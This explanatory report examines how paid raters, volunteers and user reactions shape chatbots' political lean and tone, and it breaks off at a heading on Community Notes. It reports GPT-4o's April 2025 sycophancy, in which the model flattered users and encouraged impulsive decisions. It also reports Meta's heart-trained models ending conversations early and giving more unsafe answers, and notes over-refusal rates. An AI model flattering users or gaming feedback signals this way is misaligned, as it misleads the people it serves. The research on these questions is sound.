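| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
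| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 | 0.800 | 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 | 0.810 | 0.804 | −0.006 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 | 0.786 | 0.788 | +0.002 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 | 0.780 | 0.782 | +0.002 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched every group less well than davinci did, but the drop was about twice as large for the very conservative as for liberals. The best-matched group also changed from moderates to liberals. The differences between the AI21 models were in the same direction but much smaller, and moderates remained the best-matched group.

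Much of the general drop came from text-davinci-003 putting more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. It did this with approval of Joe Biden, for example. Liberals themselves are divided on many of the questions. The amplification formula for RLHF predicts this concentration. The lean also varied by subject, and text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

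It isn't clear whether the raters explain the liberal lean of OpenAI's tuned models. The models matched people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious, and the InstructGPT contractors were young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues noticed the resemblance but warned against concluding that their method had identified the actual raters, since the workers and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. Many of the InstructGPT contractors were also Southeast Asian, and it isn't obvious where their views would fall on an American liberal-conservative scale.

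All nine models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, including the models with no human feedback, so an absence of older raters cannot fully explain the mismatch. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model, and the two therefore also differ in their original training.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

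Reward models should show the raters' influence more directly than finished chatbots do. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied a similar method to seven publicly available reward models from five developers. It gave each model a poll question with each possible answer, converted the rewards into probabilities, and compared these with the opinions of the same 60 American groups.

The result differed from the one for OpenAI's chatbots. On average, the reward models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Liberals and the very conservative ranked near the bottom, and the very liberal ranked lower still. Democrats and Republicans were next to each other in the lower part of the list.

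The rankings were also fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical orderings). Because the models came from different developers, this agreement is hard to attribute to the politics of any one group of raters. The scoring method may be partly responsible. If a reward model gives similar rewards to every answer, its probabilities are nearly flat, and it will most closely match a group whose members disagree with each other. Very liberal people tend to agree with one another, as do very conservative people, so flat probabilities would match both groups badly. This could also explain why the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes.

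Elle's finding makes it doubtful that human feedback always makes a model more left-leaning. It can't show what happened at OpenAI, because none of the seven models was OpenAI's own reward model.

### Changing only the raters

Ali and colleagues trained copies of the same models on ratings from different groups of the 1,095 Prolific participants, because comparing finished models leaves too many possible causes for any difference between them.

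The team began with prompts about gender from existing test collections. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, wrote the answers. For some of them, the team told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, with empathy or with a focus on equality. Differences between liberal and conservative raters should be easier to detect in this material than in everyday chatbot answers.

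Each participant rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. The team removed about a quarter of the people it had recruited because they failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave suspiciously uniform ratings.

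Some groups did rate the answers differently. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness and 27.9% higher for sensitivity than liberals did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and men rated them 18% lower for toxicity than women did. These percentages come from a regression on the odds of giving a higher rating, so they probably overstate the gap in actual scores. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness.

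People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rater's politics are therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer.

In the training experiment, Ali and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, women with men, and White raters with Black raters, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. They took seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimization. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

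The models' scores differed depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (a pooled difference of 0.049). The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

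Conservatives rated the original answers higher on emotional awareness, yet training on their ratings produced less of it. One plausible reason is that raters who approve of most of the existing answers mark fewer of them as needing change. Another is that GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, which would favor the models trained on liberals' ratings.

Whether these effects are large depends on what one compares them with. Training on ratings of emotional awareness from the full sample raised that score by 0.083, so the liberal–conservative difference of 0.049 is substantial. For toxicity, who rated mattered less than how the team processed the ratings:

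| Change in the training data | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes/no scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves just one label per answer. A majority vote also leaves fewer labels to train on, but that may not explain its weaker result. The company makes these choices, so two developers could hire the same raters and still end up with noticeably different models because one discarded every answer on which the raters disagreed.

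Ali and colleagues also checked whether training on ratings of one quality affected the other. They found no significant effect on emotional awareness from training on women's toxicity ratings, or on toxicity from training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness. This is some evidence against the idea that a model learns a rater's whole outlook from a narrow set of judgments. But they did not ask the trained models about taxes, immigration or other political issues, so the experiment does not show whether liberal raters make a model more liberal.

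Although liberals and conservatives gave equal numbers of ratings, the two groups may also have differed in age, country or education, and any of these could have contributed to the difference between the models.

PRISM provides further evidence that one group's preferences may be a poor guide to another's. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of choices into a short list of written principles for an AI annotator to follow. Principles drawn from one PRISM group's choices reproduced those choices better than a standard AI annotator did, but they transferred poorly to another group. The two samples were small, at 30 and 80 comparisons, and the groups were picked for their unusual preferences. PRISM's demographic records also allow training on representative panels of raters, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does.

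### Neutral conversations

Raters might also pass their views to a model through feedback on unrelated material. If Americans and Britons prefer slightly different styles of small talk, a model trained on one country's preferences might conceivably drift toward that country's opinions too. This became more plausible in 2025, when researchers found that one model could pick up another's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other had generated.

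A small experiment with PRISM data tested this for human raters. The researchers trained four copies of a language model, one each on ratings from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used only conversations that PRISM had not steered toward values or controversy, with about 600 comparisons per country. They then asked each copy up to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and measured how closely its answers matched each country's responses.

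They found no reliable transfer of opinions from the raters to the copies. The American copy matched American opinion better than the average of the other three countries, by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the British copy matched British opinion better by 0.021. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries worse than the others, by 0.033 and 0.016. None of the four differences could be statistically distinguished from zero. Every copy was closest to American and British opinion, whichever raters it had learned from, which suggests that the original training text mattered more than the ratings.

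The two copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier used to tell their writing apart was right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This null result is limited evidence because the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has only half a billion parameters, the datasets were small, and the groups differed by country rather than party. A larger model trained on millions of comparisons might show an effect that this one did not. At this scale, though, hidden transfer from neutral chat looks much weaker than the effect of ratings of political answers.

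### Training text and written guidelines

A slant may also come from a model's original training text. Some evidence for this is that models without human feedback matched older Americans poorly, and that all four copies in the PRISM experiment leaned British and American.

Further training can also move a model's political scores for reasons unrelated to the raters' politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on eight datasets for ordinary tasks such as summarization, classification and question answering, and collected 2,693 results on the test. Both the fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt significantly affected the scores. A political shift after feedback training is therefore weak evidence about the raters unless there is a comparison, such as a copy of the model trained on another group's ratings.

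Companies also tell their raters what to look for. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for InstructGPT's contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. If the instructions say that a good answer avoids taking sides, a conservative and a liberal who follow them will prefer many of the same answers. Any slant in the ratings, or lack of one, would then reflect the people who wrote the instructions more than the raters.

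A company can substantially change its model's political balance with written guidelines and no human raters. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge follows a written rubric to score answers from 1 for left-leaning to 5 for right-leaning, and training rewards a score of 3 most. A separate helpfulness score keeps the model from earning the reward with empty or evasive answers. Models trained this way treated the two sides more consistently than any leading model in the comparison. The method doesn't remove human influence, because the judge has its own training history.

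### Labels that are not stable opinions

All of this assumes that a rating expresses an opinion the rater actually holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or gave different answers when the wording changed.

When the same person rated two very similar items in PRISM, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs. The share was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

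In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency was more than random noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases.

This is a large effect for what sounds like routine quality control. A company that filters out unreliable raters to reduce noise may not realize that it is also making its definition of harm stricter. However, the scale may partly explain why consistent raters are stricter. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, the filter would be removing moderate raters along with careless ones.

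Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether ideology, demographics or psychological traits predicted which raters were inconsistent, and found at most small effects. So a pool can produce skewed labels even if its political makeup matches the public's exactly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stress or fatigue could also push many raters' judgments in the same direction, but it has no data on this yet.

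It is still unknown how much any of this affects a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Inconsistency should be worst on questions where political slant matters most, such as whether an answer about a controversial person is balanced or evasive.

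### The Washington Post's test of chatbots

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested how popular chatbots handle controversial political questions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, also leaned left more often than not, although their makers market them as alternatives to "woke" AI.

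Other tests have also found that Grok leans right. In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In October, the research studio Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

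These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the versions differed and arguing about an issue is a different task from choosing a candidate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models' answers also depended on how users described themselves, shifting toward the liberal side for self-described liberals and toward the conservative side for self-described conservatives. A test that tells the chatbot nothing about the user therefore covers only one of the many situations in which people use it.

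Even a perfect measurement of each chatbot's lean would not show what caused it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different training text, raters, guidelines and system prompts, and any or several of these could explain the gap between them. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms and politics at the University of Michigan, commented on the Post's test by pointing to the decisions that companies make. The cause of Grok's left-leaning answers in that test is just as unclear. They might come from internet text that most developers use, or from feedback that worked against the company's stated aims. To measure how much the raters contribute, a researcher would need two versions of the same chatbot, trained under the same guidelines on ratings from different people.

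## Volunteer votes and feedback buttons on chatbots

Ordinary users choose whether to rate a chatbot's answers and are rarely paid for it. Developers can survey and screen the contractors they hire, but they may know little about the users who click a thumbs-up. This feedback is still cheap and plentiful, and both Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained on it. Meta compared three versions of one model that differed only in how much weight users' heart reactions carried in training, a kind of controlled comparison that tests of finished chatbots lack.

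### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that built a public dataset for training assistants like ChatGPT, at a time when companies kept most such data private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, from more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote requests, wrote the replies a good assistant would give, and ranked one another's replies. Self-selection could therefore affect both the examples a model imitated and the preference data.

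The team posted a survey on the project's Discord chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. Of these, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. Kilcher and colleagues point out that the survey favored people who used Discord and were active when it was announced, so the figures could be off, but probably not by enough to matter. If half of the volunteers had been women, men would have had to be about eight times as likely as women to answer to produce the 89.1% figure.

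A small number of "power users" also did a significant share of the work. The project encouraged this with points, levels and daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards, which probably helped it collect so much data so quickly. The mix of languages depended on who had heard of the project. English was the most common language and Spanish the second most common, which the team attributes to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

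Kilcher and colleagues wrote that the dataset was "bound to reflect the values, perspectives, and interests of the annotators" and that the most engaged users' values were probably overrepresented. As one remedy, they suggested giving volunteers a topic, such as a random Wikipedia page, instead of letting them choose. They did not test how the contributors' age, gender or enthusiasm affected the models trained on the dataset.

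The team's method of combining rankings could have strengthened a skew before training began. Several volunteers ranked the same replies, and the team merged their rankings into one using a version of ranked pairs. This voting method accepts head-to-head results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. In the earlier election with 23 voters, it would elect B, while the Borda count elects C.

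Merging also discards the minority's view on each set of replies. In the earlier pool, 72.5% of raters prefer answer X. If three people drawn at random from that pool compare X with one other answer, a majority will prefer X about 81% of the time. A reward model trained on the merged rankings would learn the 81% rate, and RLHF could then amplify the preference for X further.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

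Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies most reward models, but here each score belongs to a whole chatbot instead of a single answer. The scores appear on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

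P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

On Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes that pick a winner, while a 55% share equals a lead of only 35 points. Arena can compare two models that have never been matched against each other because its formula estimates their strength from their results against other opponents.

A rating also depends on what voters ask. Suppose model M wins 60% of votes on coding questions and model N wins 60% on creative writing. If 70% of the votes concern code, M wins 54% overall and leads by about 28 rating points. If only 30% do, M trails by the same amount. Programmers and novelists would therefore produce opposite rankings even if they agreed on which model was better at each task.

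Arena's design removes some kinds of bias. Voters don't know whose answer they are reading, and the site picks the two models, so voters can't favor a company they like. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, gives users the option of picking the models themselves. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 19% of the votes for a winner in its Compar:IA data came from pairs that users had picked.

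### Who votes on Arena

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. In *$100M in eight months*, he told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared the site to a democracy. Unlike an election, which gives each eligible voter one vote, Arena has no list of eligible voters, and some of its users vote far more often than others.

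Arena's own figures work out to about 12 votes per 100 conversations, although some of those conversations may have been in parts of the site that don't prompt users to vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflect each user's decisions to visit Arena and to vote.

Very little is publicly known about who these people are. Arena has released some of its votes for research, including a set of about 136,000 from April to July 2025. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that this set contains no demographic information, so the language of the request is the only clue to a voter's background. The four most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Spanish was not among them, although it has about ten times as many native speakers as Polish.

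Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed an older release of about 1.8 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 under 491,867 voter identifiers. The most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes in the main sample. Because Arena derived the identifiers from network addresses, one identifier may represent a whole office or university, and one person may have several. Arena's audience has grown greatly since then, so the current share could be quite different.

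In that study, Chen and colleagues mainly analyzed votes on pairs of models that stayed the same, so they could check whether voters' judgments changed over time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Neither harder questions nor changes to the website explained the rise. It probably happened because people had become used to better models.

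Studies of product reviews usually explain falling ratings by a change in who is rating. Li and Hitt, for example, attributed falling book ratings to an author's fans reviewing first. On Arena, returning voters themselves became harsher, by about 1.9 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Falling ratings are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has lost its early enthusiasts or that its model has become worse.

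Side-by-side comparisons were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, even as more voters rejected both answers. A developer who pools thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different years may be mixing different standards, but this should be much less of a problem with comparisons.

### Whether a different crowd would rank the models differently

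*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticizes Arena for relying on self-selected voters and presents a leaderboard meant to be more representative. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, with quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and talked with two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, before picking a winner. The researchers then adjusted the results to match census demographics.

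Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, out of 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people than with younger ones.

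If Arena's voters are as young as OpenAssistant's volunteers were, its leaderboard probably ranks models like Magistral too high. These results may overstate the problem, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in selling recruited samples as an alternative to volunteers. Prolific's participants also choose to sign up, so the study compares groups within a self-selected pool.

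### Tuning models to Arena's voters

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, which gives companies a reason to please its voters in particular. By May 2025, Arena had tested more than 400 public models and run over 300 pre-release tests. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had since reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

Testing before release is ordinary product development, but it can distort a leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result.

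Publishing only the top-rated version of a model inflates its score even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical versions, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by about 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions really do differ, the company will tend to publish the one that Arena's voters like best, so their taste affects the product even if the company never trains on their votes.

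Some companies also get more data than others. Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them from the site, so their owners could see more of what visitors asked and which answers they preferred. The study concluded that this helped companies fit their models to Arena instead of improving them in general.

It is harder to say how much this has changed the chatbots people use. A company can enter one version of a model on Arena and sell another, and it may tune a model to Arena's voters because it thinks they resemble its customers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* suggests that leaderboards like this measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions. Even that may overstate what they measure, because nobody outside Arena can check whether its voters are typical.

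### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model to earn more of these hearts. They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of everyday users.

The team compared the possible signals and chose hearts because they were numerous enough to train on, clearly positive and linked to whether people kept using the chatbot. Users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

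Next, the team trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies had one, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% did. This gave replies with hearts about 111 times as much weight, relative to replies without them, as they would have had in a random sample of the chatbot's traffic. The larger share gives the reward model enough positive examples to learn from, but it adds no information about users who never give hearts.

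Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, liked it without reacting or didn't know the feature existed. Suppose 2% of users give hearts and enjoy a cheerful goodbye, while the other 98% never give hearts and find such goodbyes tiresome. Replies to the 98% are all labeled 0, with or without a goodbye, so the data doesn't record their dislike. The reward model would learn to score replies with goodbyes higher.

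In one check, Han and colleagues took a set of comparisons from Anthropic and kept one answer from each pair, labeled as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on full pairs. This shows that a developer can manage without direct comparisons. But the annotators had judged every pair, so the check does not show that missing reactions are harmless.

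Finally, the team trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two rewards came from paid annotators' judgments and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for a baseline version, 0.1 for a moderate one and 0.3 for an aggressive one. A penalty limited how far each version could drift from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million requests.

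| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the aggressive one. The larger increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but the aggressive version's tone became noticeably more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Its replies were about as long as before.

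The model also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The versions trained on hearts said things like "Bye! Sending Love!" and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version said goodbye after each line of gibberish.

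Users probably gave hearts to farewells because the conversation had gone well, not because they wanted the chatbot to leave, but training reinforced the farewells themselves. This distortion comes from when people react, so it could appear even if every user gave hearts equally often.

Han and colleagues write that hearts can increase "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but they report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero. If the scores are Bradley–Terry scores, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

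Unsafe answers became slightly more common in both versions trained on hearts. One likely reason is that users seldom reward a refusal, even when refusing is right. The team tried filtering out such cases, which helped only a little, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

The experiment is strong evidence that voluntary reactions can change a chatbot's tone, because Meta assigned users at random and varied only the weight on hearts. It is weaker evidence on whether the people who give hearts have unusual tastes, because Han and colleagues don't report how many users gave them or how those users differed from the rest. They found that hearts clustered in conversations such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, so people who used the chatbot for companionship probably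 had more influence on its personality than people who used it for homework.

The statistics also treat every reply as independent. If a few enthusiasts gave many of the hearts, the results are less certain than they look. This matters most for the moderate version, whose 95% confidence interval already runs from an increase of less than 1% to nearly 19%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began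 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals but did not explain what was new about their role in this update.

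The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how memory was handled and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

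The mechanism resembles Meta's, where giving more weight to hearts reduced helpfulness. But OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data. The evidence that thumbs contributed to the flattery is therefore the company's own informed judgment, which does not establish the size of the effect.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they used the same kind of information as the training. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good, but if people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained to flatter should do well on this test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for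 sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

This case does not show that the users who clicked differed from those who did not. Perhaps most people enjoy a compliment at first and tire of it within a week. If so, ratings from a random sample would have had the same flaw. OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback points to this explanation. But users who disliked the flattery may also have rated answers less often, like the dissatisfied eBay buyers who left no rating, or stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI published nothing about this. To tell the two explanations apart, the company could ask a random sample of users for their opinion, then ask them again a few weeks later.

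The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback. That would probably reveal problems sooner, but people who volunteer to test an unfinished chatbot are even more self-selected than those who click a thumbs-up.

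### Evidence of a political skew

No published study of these four systems shows that users' votes or reactions shifted a model's politics to the left or right. Meta tested its models for helpfulness, safety and tone, and OpenAI's two accounts do not discuss politics. Arena's public voting data does not record who cast each vote. The closest evidence concerns finished models and reward models, and it does not establish what role volunteers played.

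*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) had language models choose a candidate in the US presidential election and found that they favored Joe Biden more strongly after being trained to follow instructions. The researchers concluded that this training, which includes RLHF, had amplified the lean. But it also includes written examples and the judgments of paid raters working under company guidelines, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from those of feedback by ordinary users.

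Studies disagree on whether reward models lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that publicly available reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics. The gap was wider in larger models, although these also had different training data. Elle's later study, which used poll questions, found no such lean. The results may differ because the studies used different models or because scoring a political statement is a different task from answering a poll.

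*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked 7,434 participants what they thought of models' answers to prompts from Reddit users, and collected 208,152 judgments. For every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative. Like the Washington Post's test, the study measured a lean but did not identify its cause.

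OpenAssistant's team gave one of its models some political tests and reported that the model's answers were more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but stressed that the results were very preliminary. If the results are right, a pool made up largely of young men did not produce an obvious political lean. The instructions may have helped, because they told volunteers to present at least two common viewpoints when someone asked the assistant for its opinion, and not to rank replies by their personal beliefs.

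Flattery could affect a model's political answers without giving it a fixed lean. If users from every party reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, it may learn to tell liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. But if most of the people giving feedback belong to one party, training could reward both agreement with the user and that party's views. This is why xAI's use of feedback from X's users matters for Grok.

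## Community Notes: who rates, and what the scoring rule corrects

Community Notes is a program on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. These volunteers are as self-selected as the people who click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, but outsiders can study them in far more detail because X publishes their ratings under pseudonymous IDs and the code that scores the notes. The program tries to correct for a one-sided crowd by showing a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

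### How a note reaches the public

Twitter launched Community Notes in the United States in January 2021 as Birdwatch. To join, a user needs a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on the platform and no recent rule violations. New members can only rate notes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, explain that members can write notes once their "rating impact" reaches five. This score rises when a member's rating matches a note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. The requirement helps keep out trolls, but also gives newcomers a reason to predict the consensus instead of giving their own opinion.

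Members may write a note on any post they find misleading. Other members rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to give the note one of three labels. X shows "Helpful" notes to everyone, beneath the post. It shows notes labeled "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings" only to members. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) reports that the label usually locks after two weeks, and that X uses five versions of the algorithm to suit different regions, languages and topics.

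X published only 8.3% of the Community Notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Some of the rest attract too few raters. Others may attract dozens, but X holds them back because their early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, as the R Street Institute explains in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a review of notes written by AI.

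Unlike most paid raters, members of Community Notes choose what to rate. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the current scoring rule, which they developed at Twitter. They found that members mostly wrote and rated notes on posts they came across while using Twitter normally. People who followed a post's author were also more likely to rate the notes on it. Self-selection therefore affects which notes each member rates, as well as who joins.

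### Partisan rating under the first rule

At first, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. Researchers often call this a majority rule, although the threshold is much higher than a majority. It still gave a small minority little protection, because a side that supplied at least 84% of a note's raters could get the note displayed without any support from the other side.

Allen, Martel and Rand studied how politics influenced members' ratings in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary of the research, a member's party often predicted a judgment better than the content did. Members tended to judge political opponents' posts negatively and rate their notes as unhelpful.

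Still, the tweets members flagged were often misleading. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of them, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag in 86% of cases. The sample was small, and agreement from a single fact-checker is an easy standard to meet. But Martel concluded that partisanship is a good incentive for checking facts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a later study in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others without a notable drop in quality, so a program that turned them away would lose much of its labor.

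### The bridging formula

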